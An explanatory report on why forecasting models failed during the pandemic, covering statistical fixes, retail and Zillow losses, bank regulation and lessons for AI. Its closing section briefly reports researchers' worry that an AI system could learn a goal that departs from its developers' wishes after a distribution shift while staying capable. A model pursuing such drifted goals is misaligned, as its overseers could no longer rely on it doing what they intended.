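To compare the models, the researchers added up the logarithms of the probabilities that each had given to the actual figures from March 2020 to February 2021. The version with missing values scored about 950 points below the ordinary stochastic-volatility model, probably mostly because a model that discards extreme months gives almost no probability to another extreme month. A simpler version of the new model, with only the rare, large outliers, scored best. Without March to June 2020, the outlier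 models' scores were very similar to the ordinary model's, so their advantage came almost entirely from those four months.

The researchers still preferred the version with both kinds of outlier, because it forecast slightly better over longer periods in tests on data from 1975 to 2017. It had a modest advantage over ordinary stochastic volatility in those calmer years.

The three approaches differ mainly in how long they assume large shocks last. Schorfheide and Song's approach assumes that they stop after June 2020, Lenza and Primiceri's assumes that they fade gradually, and Carriero's assumes that most are over within a month. A compromise is to give each pandemic month its own indicator but limit how much of that month the indicator can explain. *Pandemic Priors* points out that setting no limit is the same as deleting the months. In its test on economic data, the best setting discounted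 most of the information from the pandemic but kept some.

### Weights and mixtures in machine learning

Many machine-learning programs let engineers give each training case a weight. A common choice is recency weighting, in which the weight halves after a fixed time:

weight = 0.5^(age of the case / half-life)

In 2021, weighting data by recency often gave lockdown data more weight than pre-pandemic data, rather than less. With a half-life of six months, a model trained in April 2021 gives a sale from April 2020 a weight of 1/4 and a sale from April 2019 a weight of 1/16, so the lockdown sale counts four times as much as the normal one. This improves predictions if lockdown habits last but makes them worse if people return to their old habits.

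Adulyasak and colleagues expected the move to online groceries to last and the extreme prices for hand sanitiser to be temporary, so no single weight for data from spring 2020 suits both. A retailer could give those months full weight in a model of how people order and very little in a model of prices.

Deleting everything from before the pandemic has its own cost, because some habits never changed. For example, people who buy hot dogs still tend to buy buns. Many models also need more data than a few recent months can supply. Adulyasak and colleagues therefore recommend a mixture:

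1. Divide the history into the time before the pandemic, the waves of panic buying and the steadier period afterwards.
2. Draw a random sample from each of the earlier periods, using different proportions.
3. Combine the samples with the data from the steadier period, train the model, measure its performance and adjust the proportions.

Sampling one in ten lockdown cases has roughly the same effect as giving each a weight of 0.1. In the third step, if the retailer tries many mixtures and picks the one that does best on last month's sales, it may choose one that suits only that month. It should hold back some later weeks for a final check.

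Adulyasak and colleagues also list common problems with pandemic data and possible remedies.

| Problem | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|
| Shoppers changed their behaviour | Algorithms that detect changes and anomalies, and continuous monitoring |
| Sales records missed demand when stock ran out | Estimates based on how fast products sold while in stock, and other corrections for lost sales |
| Too little relevant training data | Artificially expanded data, models trained across many products and stores, frequent retraining, and systems that combine human and machine forecasts |

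The remedies for the first problem only show that behaviour has changed, so the retailer still has to choose what to do with the data. Training on data from many stores helps with the third problem when the stores are affected at different times, but in March 2020 most were affected at once.

The article doesn't compare the mixture with simpler choices, and such comparisons are rare for machine-learning models. Instacart and DoorDash changed their training windows in opposite directions, but neither company isolated the effect of its change.

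### Measuring the shock directly

An indicator treats every lockdown month the same, although some restrictions were stricter than others. A model can instead use an input that measures the disruption. Suppose an index of restrictions was zero until February 2020 and then 60, 80 and 70 in the three months when the shop sold 40, 20 and 30 packs. For each point on the index, the shop sold one pack fewer than its usual 100. If the index falls to 20 in June, the model forecasts sales of 80 packs. Deleting or marking the lockdown data could not have produced that forecast.

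Such inputs reduced errors in forecasts of Chinese searches for masks and of French electricity load. Ng's *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) also uses them, adding a separate "virus factor" to a model of the American economy so that the pandemic doesn't distort the factors that drive ordinary booms and recessions. According to Carriero and colleagues, once Ng had used pandemic indicators to remove the virus's effects from the data, the economy's responses to other shocks looked similar before and after the virus arrived. That supports keeping older data in the training set, at least for models of the economy as a whole.

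A direct measure can also stop a model from attributing an effect to the wrong cause. During the pandemic, people went to supermarkets less often but bought more on each visit. Adulyasak and colleagues warn that a model might attribute the larger baskets to promotions running at the time, which could lead it to recommend repeating them. A model with an input for restrictions or the number of visits is more likely to separate the effects of promotions and restrictions, provided the two didn't always change together.

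The main limitation of using restrictions as a model input is that a forecast needs their future level. A grid operator usually knows tomorrow's restrictions because governments announce them, but a clothing retailer ordering stock six months ahead has to forecast them first. The effect of a given level of restrictions can also change as people get used to them, which is a form of concept drift.

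### Models that still contain 2020 and 2021

Builders of models with long histories handle the pandemic years in different ways.

*Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) keeps the pandemic data but isolates them. The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. The method adds a separate Covid factor, estimated from the eight quarters of 2020 and 2021, and allows for larger shocks by adapting Lenza and Primiceri's method to quarterly data. In one step, it also cuts off its estimates at the start of 2020 so that the pandemic's extreme values can't change the estimates for earlier years.

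*A Three-Factor Hull-White Scenario Generator for Macro-Financial Stress Forecasting* (2026) treats pandemic weeks like any others in its main equation, which links weekly economic and market figures to interest rates. The researchers estimated the equation on all 757 weeks from July 2010 to December 2024, about 14% of which fall in 2020 and 2021. The equation assumes that shocks have the same typical size throughout.

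For a model that generates stress scenarios, deleting the pandemic data could do more harm than keeping it. The data begin after the 2008 financial crisis, so without 2020 they would contain few severe shocks. But a model that assumes a single typical size for shocks probably overstates the volatility of ordinary weeks and still gives almost no probability to a week like those of March 2020. Allowing the typical size to change would address both problems.

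Other researchers measure accuracy separately for the pandemic. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) reports forecast errors for 2020 and 2021 apart from those for normal times and the financial crisis. Schorfheide and Song had recommended assessing the first months of the pandemic separately, since a few extreme values can decide which model looks best. If a model has an error of 1 in each of 39 quarters and an error of 30 in the 40th, the 40th quarter accounts for 96% of the total squared error.

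How much the pandemic data distort a retrained model depends on what the model estimates from them. In Schorfheide and Song's comparison, keeping all the data hardly changed the central forecasts for 2021 but widened the ranges around them. Their data went back to 1964, which diluted the effect of the extreme months. Seasonal estimates are easier to distort, because each year supplies only one April. If a shop sold 100 packs in each of nine Aprils and 20 in the April of the lockdown, its ten-year average would be 92. Unless it marked or removed the lockdown, it would order 8% too little every April.

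## 2021 and 2022: forecasts that expected the pandemic pattern to last

In 2021 and 2022, many people returned to their old habits, and forecasts that had adapted to the pandemic broke a second time. The timing of this break was harder to handle than that of the first. Engineers knew when the first one began because governments had announced the lockdowns, but they had no such date for when people would stop buying garden furniture, and old habits returned at different times for different products. Lenders had a similar problem when government support ended and defaults rose again.

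### A temporary spike and a lasting jump

If weekly sales jump from 100 packs to 300, the sales records look the same at first whether the jump is permanent or temporary. More weeks of data help tell the two apart only if temporary surges tend to be short. Suppose a forecaster initially thinks the two are equally likely, and that a temporary surge has a 20% chance of ending each week. After ten more weeks at 300, the chance that the jump is temporary has dropped to about 10%. Pandemic habits were temporary but lasted longer, like a surge with only a 2% chance of ending each week, which lasts about a year on average. In that case, the chance that the jump is temporary is still 45% after the same ten weeks.

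The shop has to order something in the meantime. Suppose each pack it is short costs it 3 in lost profit and each extra pack costs it 1.

| | Demand stays at 300 | Demand returns to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 300 | 0 | 200 |
| Order 100 | 600 | 0 |

If demand stays high with probability p, ordering 300 has an expected cost of 200 × (1 − p) and ordering 100 has an expected cost of 600 × p. These are equal when p is one quarter, so the larger order is better when p is above one quarter. Ordering an amount in between is never better than the better of these two orders.

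At p = 40%, for example, the larger order has an expected cost of 120 and the smaller one 240, but the larger order still leaves the shop with 200 surplus packs 60% of the time. A surplus is therefore weak evidence of a bad decision. A four-week average would also have produced a surplus, without anyone making a decision.

In general, the larger order pays when p exceeds:

cost of one too many / (cost of one too many + cost of one too few)

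If the shop can sell its surplus only at a deep discount, and so also loses 3 on each extra pack, the threshold rises to one half. The calculation also depends on how quickly a firm can reverse a decision. A shop that orders weekly can correct a mistake the following week, but a company that builds a warehouse has to pay for it for years.

### Shopify

Shopify, a Canadian maker of software for online shops, increased its sales by 86% in 2020 and 57% in 2021, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). The Logic reported that Shopify tried to double its engineering staff in 2021. On 26 July 2022 the company cut about 10% of its staff, or nearly 1,000 people. In a memo quoted by Fortune (2022), its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, wrote that the company had bet that the online share of retail spending would "permanently leap ahead by 5 or even 10 years".

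The bet failed. According to BetaKit, Lütke wrote that the online share was returning to roughly where pre-pandemic data would have put it. It was still growing, but without the five-year leap. A forecaster who left out the pandemic data and extended the earlier trend would have done better than one who included the surge.

Lütke took responsibility for the decision and didn't blame a model. The memo, reproduced in Value Added Resource's *Shopify Announces Layoffs, 10% Reduction In Workforce*, describes the company asking whether the surge was temporary or "a new normal". He reasoned that if there was any chance of a lasting change, Shopify had to expand to match it. This resembles the ordering calculation but leaves out the threshold. With costs of 3 and 1, a 10% chance would not justify the larger order, whose expected cost would be 180, against 60 for the smaller one. The memo gives neither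 the odds nor the costs, so we can't tell from it whether the bet was unreasonable or unlucky.

### Amazon, Target and Walmart

Amazon roughly doubled its warehouse and delivery network in the two years to early 2022. In April 2022 its finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, told investors the company had more space than it needed. He estimated that the excess space added about $2 billion to first-quarter costs compared with a year earlier, though part of that increase came from the comparison with early 2021, when the network was unusually full. In July, Amazon said it would delay or cancel 16 warehouse openings in the United States, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Cuts Workforce 10% as Ecommerce Demand Cools*.

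Amazon's expansion was at least partly a management decision. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders that the company had chosen to build towards the high end of its demand forecasts to avoid running short of space. That is sensible if turning away orders costs more than leaving space unused. Amazon had to commit to many of the buildings 18 to 24 months ahead, when online demand was still close to its peak. It has not published the forecasts, so outsiders can't tell whether 2022 demand fell inside the predicted range.

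Target, an American chain that sells clothes, furniture and groceries, had stock worth $15.1 billion at the end of April 2022, 43% more than a year earlier. On 7 June it announced that it would cut prices and cancel orders, and lowered its expected operating margin for the quarter to about 2%, less than three weeks after suggesting around 5%. Walmart's stock was worth about $61 billion at the end of April, up 32%. In July Walmart cut its profit forecast because high food and fuel prices had left customers with less to spend on other goods, and it had to mark down clothing in particular.

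These percentages exaggerate the forecasting errors. Inflation raised the value of the same quantity of goods, and stock had been unusually low in the spring of 2021. Retailers had also ordered early to allow for slow shipping, so some goods arrived before they were needed when shipping sped up. Others arrived after their season had ended, and these counted as surplus even if the demand forecast had been correct, as with garden chairs ordered for April that arrived in August.

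Part of the surplus came from misjudged demand. Target's managers said they had not expected customers to move spending away from televisions, kitchen appliances and outdoor furniture so fast. Neither retailer has disclosed what its models predicted or how often staff overrode them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the error came from the models and how much from staff.

### How Zillow priced homes

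There is far more evidence about Zillow, an American property website that began buying and reselling homes in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. Much of it comes from a lawsuit by investors, whose *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed by lead plaintiff Jaeger, quotes former employees and press reports. These are allegations rather than findings. The complaint describes how Zillow normally set a price:

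1. Start with the Zestimate, an algorithm's estimate of the home's current value.
2. Have pricing analysts adjust it.
3. Use other models to predict how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time.
4. Offer the owner the predicted resale price.
5. Inspect the home and subtract the cost of repairs to get the final offer.

Zillow expected to make most of its money from fees and aimed to keep its return on each home within two percentage points of breaking even. Zillow Group (2021) explained on its third-quarter earnings call that this required forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead. Zillow could therefore make a badly wrong offer even when its Zestimate of a home's current value was accurate.

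In February 2021, Zillow's chief analytics officer said that when owners turned down an offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price differed from the offer by less than 1%. This was a poor test of the prices Zillow paid, because it covered only homes Zillow didn't buy. In a simple model, Zillow's offers are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5%, and owners know exactly what their homes are worth. If only the tenth of owners with the most generous offers accept, Zillow overpays by almost 9% on average. In practice, about 10% of serious sellers accepted, though owners also cared about speed and convenience.

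### From too low to too high

American house prices rose so fast in early 2021 that Zillow's models underestimated them. Its offers were too low, so it earned a return of about 5.5% per home before interest in the first quarter, well above its target range, but bought fewer homes than planned. In the second half of the year, prices rose much more slowly.

Zillow could lose money on a home even when prices were rising, if they rose more slowly than its model predicted. Suppose a home is worth $400,000 and the model predicts that prices will rise 1.5% a month for five months. Zillow offers about $430,900, before repairs and fees. If prices rise only 0.5% a month, the home sells for about $410,100 and Zillow loses almost $21,000. Zillow's public forecast was also optimistic. *Zillow changes its 2022 real estate outlook* (Lambert, 2021) reports that in September 2021 Zillow predicted prices would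 rise another 11.7% over 12 months, and that it had changed this outlook by mid-November.

Meanwhile, Zillow was buying more homes than ever. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it bought 1,856 in the first quarter, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third, when it sold only 3,032. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) describes what happened next. On 18 October, Zillow paused new purchases and blamed a backlog of renovations. On 31 October, analysts at KeyBanc reported that it was listing many homes for less than it had paid. On 2 November, it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut a quarter of its staff.

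In its results that day, Zillow Group (2021) reduced the value of its homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had not yet bought. Zillow Group reported that the segment that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax in 2021. The Real Deal (2022) reported an average loss of about $25,000 per home sold, before interest.

### Algorithm, add-ons or renovations

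Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting. He told investors that the company had been unable to predict prices accurately "in both directions", and that returns had swung from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth.

The investors blamed Zillow's managers. According to the complaint, Zillow launched a plan in spring 2021 called Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with its larger rival Opendoor. Zillow added a margin to the prices set by its algorithm and analysts so that more owners would accept its offers. The Wall Street Journal reported that one such add-on could reach 7%. A former employee who worked on forecasting said that by July several add-ons together raised offers by an average of 7% to 8%, and that Zillow had not changed the algorithms to produce this increase.

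If that average is right, the add-ons could explain roughly 55% to 75% of the 11 to 13 percentage point swing in returns. They would explain less if 7% was the maximum instead of the average. Some increase was reasonable, since Zillow had been underpaying. Adding 4% to offers would have brought a return of 5.76% back inside the target range, but adding 7% or 8% left little room for a slowdown.

The add-ons may not have been purely a human decision either. A former pricing analyst recalled valuing one home at $800,000 and the system then adding $75,000. The analyst believed such additions reflected where the machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days, but couldn't give a specific basis for this. When analysts complained, the team insisted the amounts were correct. If the analyst was right, at least some add-ons were forecasts that the boom would continue. The rise in purchases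 doesn't settle the matter, because Zillow also introduced a faster-reacting version of the Zestimate in June.

Renovation delays were a third possible cause of Zillow's losses. Zillow blamed the delays on shortages of labour and materials, while former employees said it had driven contractors away by cutting the rates it paid, by about 20% according to one of them. Holding a home reportedly cost about $225 a day, so a two-month delay would cost $13,500 per home and leave Zillow exposed to the market for longer. But Zillow attributed the $304 million write-down to having paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. A renovation backlog alone doesn't explain that, so the prices Zillow paid were probably the larger problem.

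Zillow chose to close the business, although Barton said it could have adjusted its models and carried on, and he thought it could solve its forecasting problems in most markets. To become consistently profitable, Zillow Offers would have had to grow much larger, and the same percentage error would then have put far more money at risk.

No court has decided which explanation is right. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit let investors sue as a group but did not rule on whether Zillow had misled them. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026 (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*). Just over three weeks later, Zillow agreed to settle for $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). If a judge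 approves the settlement, there will be no trial to establish how much of the loss came from the algorithm.

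## Whether the failures could have been prevented

Zillow's investors argued that its managers should have known they were paying too much. One could accuse firms in general of something similar in 2020: experts had warned of a pandemic for years, so the people who ran prediction models should have been ready. This accusation combines four separate claims:

- People could have foreseen that a pandemic would come.
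- They could have foreseen its date.
- They could have foreseen how it would change behaviour.
- Firms could have built systems that failed safely without foreseeing any of this.

A firm that had no way of knowing when the pandemic would start could still have been negligent if a cheap precaution would have limited the damage from any sudden change.

### The pandemic and its date

The British Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) gave a flu pandemic a high probability but said nobody could predict when it would happen. It forecast symptoms in up to half the population, 20,000 to 750,000 deaths, and many absences from work. It forecast at most about 100 deaths from newly emerging diseases, the category that COVID-19 belonged to.

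In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned in *A World at Risk* that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy.

Neither warning included a date. The 2015 edition of the British register put the chance of a flu pandemic within five years at between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2, according to the UK government's *Chapter 7*, part of a report on public health. That is roughly 1% to 13% a year. A retailer could use this estimate to decide whether to prepare, but it couldn't tell from it which week to stop trusting its forecasts.

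Nassim Taleb, whose 2007 book *The Black Swan* popularised that name for rare, catastrophic surprises, objected when people applied it to COVID-19. Bernard Avishai's New Yorker article *The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan but a Portent of a More Fragile Global System* sets out Taleb's view and describes the pandemic as "wholly predictable". *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) makes the narrower claim that researchers can know the general properties of some events without being able to predict them.

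By one estimate, the chance that a pandemic kills more than x people falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α) for large x, with α below 1. If α were 0.5, a pandemic 100 times as deadly would be only 10 times as rare. When α is below 1, the worst cases dominate the average, so a single forecast of the death toll means little, and governments should prepare for extremes. This is a good argument for preparing, but a firm couldn't have used it to predict when its forecasts would fail.

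### Effects on behaviour

Travel companies had the most relevant experience. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States grounded commercial flights for two days, and passenger numbers took almost three years to recover. In May 2003, at the height of the SARS outbreak, traffic at Asia-Pacific airlines was about 35% below its earlier level. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board noted that tourist arrivals in Sierra Leone halved between 2013 and 2014, when Ebola reached the country. An airline could have learned from these episodes that booking curves can fail suddenly, but not how to set fares when world traffic fell by 90%.

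Other firms had less to learn from. The 2009 flu pandemic killed at least 18,500 people but led to no national lockdowns, so a retailer searching its records for the effects of a pandemic would probably have found very little.

Governments had considered some of the measures they later took. The WHO's *Non-pharmaceutical public health measures*, an October 2019 guide to limiting flu outbreaks, has chapters on closing schools, workplaces and borders. But few officials had planned for keeping whole populations at home. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry, Hallett (2024) calls the March 2020 stay-at-home order "hitherto unimaginable". George Osborne, a former British finance minister, told the inquiry that, as far as he knew, no Western finance ministry had planned for people staying at home for months. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse said scientists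 and officials had improvised lockdown during the emergency.

Lockdowns also depended on decisions that nobody had yet made. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, they became inevitable only because of what the country's four governments did and failed to do. To predict its April 2020 sales, a clothing chain would have had to predict these decisions before ministers had considered them.

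The technology writer Alex Danco drew a similar distinction in *Black Swan Events* (2020), writing that plenty of people had seen a pandemic coming, but apparently no one had considered what would happen if every small business closed at once for three months.

Richard Hughes, then head of Britain's official economic forecaster, told the inquiry that the broad effects of a catastrophe are predictable even though its timing is hard to predict, and that economists had paid far too little attention to pandemics. His argument is convincing for travel, where any serious pandemic would reduce demand, but less convincing for credit. A lender that had known in 2019 exactly how high unemployment would go would still have forecast far too many defaults, because it would not have known about the government support that prevented them.

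### What forecasters already knew

Economists had worried about this kind of failure for decades. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, quote three economists who warned in October 1941 that relationships that held from 1935 to 1939 might no longer exist. In 1947 Lawrence Klein questioned whether a forecaster would use equations for peacetime behaviour to predict wartime employment.

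In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that government policy could cause such failures because the relationships economists find in past data reflect choices people made under the policies they expected at the time. When the policy changes, people choose differently, and the old relationships no longer hold.

Suppose households have always spent 80 cents of each extra dollar they earned, because most pay rises last. A model trained on this history predicts that they will spend $800 of a one-off government payment of $1,000. If households expect no more payments, they may spend $300 and save the rest. More data on pay rises would only narrow the margin of error around the $800 prediction, without correcting it.

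Lucas criticised the use of such models to choose government policies, but his argument, which describes concept drift with a known cause, also applies to the loan-loss models of 2020. A bank that took it seriously would have distrusted its default forecasts as soon as Congress passed the CARES Act. The bank still would not have known what to forecast instead, because nobody had observed how American households respond to that combination of job losses and support.

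Computer scientists had studied the problem too. Wang cites work on covariate shift from 2000, a book on dataset shift from 2008 and a survey of concept drift from 2014. Since 2011, supervisors had also asked American banks, in guidance called SR 11-7, to monitor their models, to consider whether changes in products or market conditions called for recalibration, and to test models under conditions outside the range of ordinary expectations. Banks therefore had warning that models could fail this way, although SR 11-7 left them to choose their own methods.

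### Why a change in the average does most damage

In the 1990s, Michael Clements and David Hendry concluded that the main cause of severe forecast failure was a sudden shift in an average, which they call a location shift. Other faults in a model usually do little harm as long as nothing shifts, because its errors stay about the same size as before.

Consider a café that forecasts its sales of cold drinks as:

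cups sold = 100 + 4 × (temperature − 20)

Suppose a café forecasts daily sales of 100 cups when the temperature is 20°C, its average, and adds 4 cups for each degree above that or subtracts 4 for each degree below. If customers become less sensitive to heat, so that each degree changes sales by only 2 cups, the forecast will be too high on hot days and too low on cool ones, but the errors will average zero. If average sales instead drop to 40 cups and the effect of temperature stays the same, every forecast will be 60 cups too high until someone changes the 100.

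Castle and colleagues add that the errors would still average zero if the averages of the inputs changed too, but in their equations this is true only if the forecaster also updates those averages in the model. That condition matters because many inputs moved a long way in 2020.

Many economic models make the problem worse because they forecast a return to normal. Suppose a model predicts that sales will move halfway back to their old average of 100 each week. If sales fall to 40 and stay there, the model will keep predicting 70. One remedy, called intercept correction, adds the model's latest error to its next forecast, which in this case lowers the forecast from 70 to 40.

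| Week after the fall | Actual sales | Original model | With the latest error added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 70 | 40 |

From the second week on, the original model predicts a recovery to 70 every week and is 30 too high. The corrected forecast overshoots once and is then right. Differencing, another remedy, uses the latest changes in the data instead of the gap to the old average, and in this example it gives the same forecasts as the correction.

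The correction makes forecasts less accurate in calm periods. If the original model is right apart from random errors, adding last week's error to the forecast makes the typical forecast error about 41% larger. Castle and colleagues compare such methods to insurance, whose value depends on how often shifts occur and how large they are. They also note that many past forecasts failed even though forecasters had used intercept corrections.

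*Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 2008; journal version 1996) examined ways of making forecasts more robust to such changes, so the remedies were not new in 2020. But Castle and Hendry concede in *Seeing into the Future* that no known method protects against a shift that happens after the forecast. The error in the first week of the table was unavoidable. A firm can reasonably be blamed only for the errors that continued after it had data showing the change. A grocer with daily sales figures therefore has much less excuse for continued errors than a lender that must wait for borrowers to default.

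### What firms could have done in 2019

A firm can test its systems against a sudden change without knowing what might cause it. *SynForecast* (2026) describes a simple test of this kind. The researchers generated 300 artificial monthly series, each 12 years long, and made a copy of each with one lasting jump added. They then used three forecasting methods to predict the last 18 months of both versions, so any difference in accuracy came from the jump.

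Forecasting by copying the figure from the same month a year earlier worked as well as before unless the jump had happened within the last year. A neural network that used only the latest 18 months of data did badly when the jump fell within that period. AutoETS, a standard statistical method that uses the whole history, handled a jump six months before the forecast far better than the other two.

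A retailer could have run a similar test in 2019 by tripling the recent sales figures for one product group and cutting those for another by 90%. It would have seen how many weeks its forecasts took to catch up and whether its software placed absurd orders, though it would not have learned that toilet paper would sell out.

Scenario tests are less reliable for predicting losses. The Federal Reserve's most severe scenario for its 2020 bank stress tests, published that February, had unemployment peaking at 10%. The actual rate went well above that within three months, yet borrowers missed fewer payments than before, so the scenario overstated the effect of job losses on borrowers.

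Limits on automated action were also practical, but they suit decisions where doing too little does much less harm than doing too much. A cap on daily spending would have protected a hotel whose advertising software kept bidding for customers who no longer booked. A rule that no order may rise by more than 50% a week would have hurt a grocer facing three times the normal demand, because orders would have taken three weeks to catch up.

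A limit that sends unusual decisions to staff can also send them more than they can review. Suppose 20 of a shop's 10,000 products exceed the limit in a normal week, which two planners can handle. If 4,000 exceed it in March 2020, the shop needs a default for the products the planners can't get to, such as repeating the previous week's order.

Manual control works best where people have kept practising. According to New America, the University of Michigan's health system switched off an algorithm that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. During the pandemic, the algorithm flagged more than twice as many patients as before. Some of the warnings may have been right, because more patients were seriously ill. The hospitals could do without the algorithm because doctors and nurses still knew how to recognise sepsis. A retailer that had automated its ordering years earlier might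 have had nobody who could take over.

Planners could have rehearsed by ordering the 50 most important products by hand for one day every few months. They would have learned how long it took and which information they lacked. Such practice doesn't guarantee better decisions, since experts in the 2021 competition slightly worsened their own electricity forecasts. But it would have given firms a usable fallback.

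Britain's experience suggests that a written plan is not enough. Hallett found that the government had not updated its 2011 pandemic strategy before COVID-19 arrived, and then almost entirely abandoned it. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, suggested giving such documents an expiry date. Overrides and changed thresholds would also benefit from expiry dates, because they can do harm if nobody removes them.

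### Whether precautions were worth the cost

Firms could argue that their models earned more in normal years than they lost in 2020. Suppose an automated ordering system makes a retailer $5 million more than ordering by hand in a normal year, but $15 million less in a year of sudden change. The system is still worth having unless more than a quarter of years bring sudden change. Many firms could probably defend their models this way, although few, if any, have published the figures.

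This justifies using the model, but not the lack of a fallback. A fallback that costs $200,000 a year to maintain and rehearse and saves $5 million in a bad year is worth having if bad years come more often than once in 25. The British register's estimates for a flu pandemic ranged from about once in 100 years to once in eight years, so the risk of a pandemic alone might not justify the cost.

A fallback is easier to justify if it also works in other emergencies. The 2017 register covers floods, cyber attacks, volcanic eruptions and power cuts, among other risks. A senior Treasury official told the inquiry that the available staff could not prepare a detailed plan for every contingency. Vallance agreed that nobody could prepare a specific response to everything, and recommended general capabilities instead. For a retailer, these would include an alarm on forecast errors, a simple backup forecast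 and planners who can use it.

The case that firms were negligent is therefore weak if it rests on their failure to forecast the lockdowns, but stronger if they had no quick way to notice and limit errors. DoorDash, for example, had no general drift monitor at the time. A monitor would not have prevented the first bad forecasts, but it could have shortened the time the company relied on them.

### Changes in the rules

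In May 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, published supervisory statement SS1/23, which tightened its expectations for how banks manage their models. The statement took effect a year later and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks should keep an inventory of their models, rank them by risk and have independent staff validate them. They should also have procedures for models that perform badly, and arrange independent reviews of manual adjustments such as the overlays of 2020.

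American supervisors have moved the other way. On 17 April 2026 they replaced SR 11-7, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The new guidance still covers testing and monitoring, but supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents, on which the agencies plan to ask for comments.

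Neither set of rules applies to grocers, airlines or online shops, whose models accounted for many of the failures in 2020. But government planning has broadened. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) includes pandemics from unknown pathogens and gives them a 5% to 25% likelihood.

### The tariffs of 2025

US tariffs brought forecasters another sudden change in 2025. On 2 April President Trump announced tariffs on goods from almost every country, and a week later he suspended most of the increases for 90 days. Companies had already rushed to import goods before the tariffs began. US imports reached a record in March and fell by about 16% in April. A forecast that treated the March surge as normal demand would have been too high, as would a retailer's orders based on the panic buying of 2020.

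Published error figures for companies' models in early 2025 are hard to find, so there is no good evidence that firms coped better then than in 2020. GDPNow, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's model for estimating economic growth in the current quarter, is a clearer example. In early 2025, traders worried about tariffs shipped large amounts of gold to the United States. The national accounts exclude gold bought as an investment, but the model counted it like other imports, which lowered its estimate of growth.

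The bank's economists identified the problem and began publishing an adjusted estimate in March. For the first quarter, the standard model's final estimate was an annual rate of −2.7%, and the adjusted model's was −1.5%. The first official figure was −0.3%, so the adjustment halved the error. The economists could act quickly because they understood how the model used each input. Retraining on recent data would have been slower and might have built a false relationship between imports and growth into the model.

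Some companies also planned more openly for different outcomes. In April 2025 United Airlines gave investors two profit forecasts for the year, one for a stable economy and one for a recession. Publishing both was sensible, but it doesn't show whether the airline's pricing models had improved. Upstart's more sensitive lending models overreacted that summer.

Even good forecasts during the 2025 tariffs would have been weak evidence that firms were ready for another pandemic. The tariffs changed prices and the timing of orders, but shops stayed open and people could still travel, so much of what models had learned about customers still applied.

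## What the episode suggests about more advanced AI

Most models that failed in 2020 estimated one quantity, such as next week's sales, from a fixed list of inputs. By 2026, many companies also used general-purpose models, which can answer questions, write software, search the web and work on one task for hours. These differ so much from sales-forecasting models that some lessons people draw from 2020 rest only on analogy. Other lessons are about how people test and supervise automated systems, and depend less on the kind of model.

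### Who has drawn lessons

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote *Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI* during the pandemic. The paper attributed the failures in online retail, stock control and fraud detection to the same problem, a signal that had stopped being reliable. An earlier example was Google's flu model, which estimated the spread of flu from people's searches. By 2013 it was predicting twice as much flu as there was, apparently in part because changes Google made to its own product had altered how people searched.

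CSET argued that machine-learning systems handle such changes badly and, worse, often fail to detect them. It advised caution wherever mistakes would have serious consequences, especially if opponents are trying to fool the system or if familiar relationships in the data might suddenly change. It considered machine learning safest where new data keep arriving and no single decision matters much, as in translation. The evidence from 2020 supports the point about new data, since electricity forecasts improved within weeks while lenders waited months for outcomes. The claim that systems often fail to detect changes may be out of date, because it describes systems that could not process news reports.

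Slides from a University of Illinois course on AI briefly give Covid-19 as an example of a black swan that causes both human and computer systems to fail, and list robustness to black swans among the problems of AI safety. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) discusses robustness more generally, as one of four research problems alongside monitoring, alignment and reducing hazards in deployment.

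Some AI safety researchers worry more specifically that a system might learn a goal that matches its developers' wishes during training but departs from them after a distribution shift. The failures of 2020 provide no direct evidence for this, only an analogy, because those models became less accurate, whereas a system with the wrong goal could remain very capable.

### Lessons that may carry over

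Good test results are weak evidence of how a model will perform in conditions the tests left out. The airline's add-on model passed thorough cross-validation and then became no better than guessing. The same can happen with any kind of model. Suppose a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure. If real use resembled the tests, its failure rate would very probably be below 0.3%. But if 1% of real use involves conditions the tests left out, and the system fails half the time there, its true failure rate is at least 0.5%, and more tests of the same kind would not show it.

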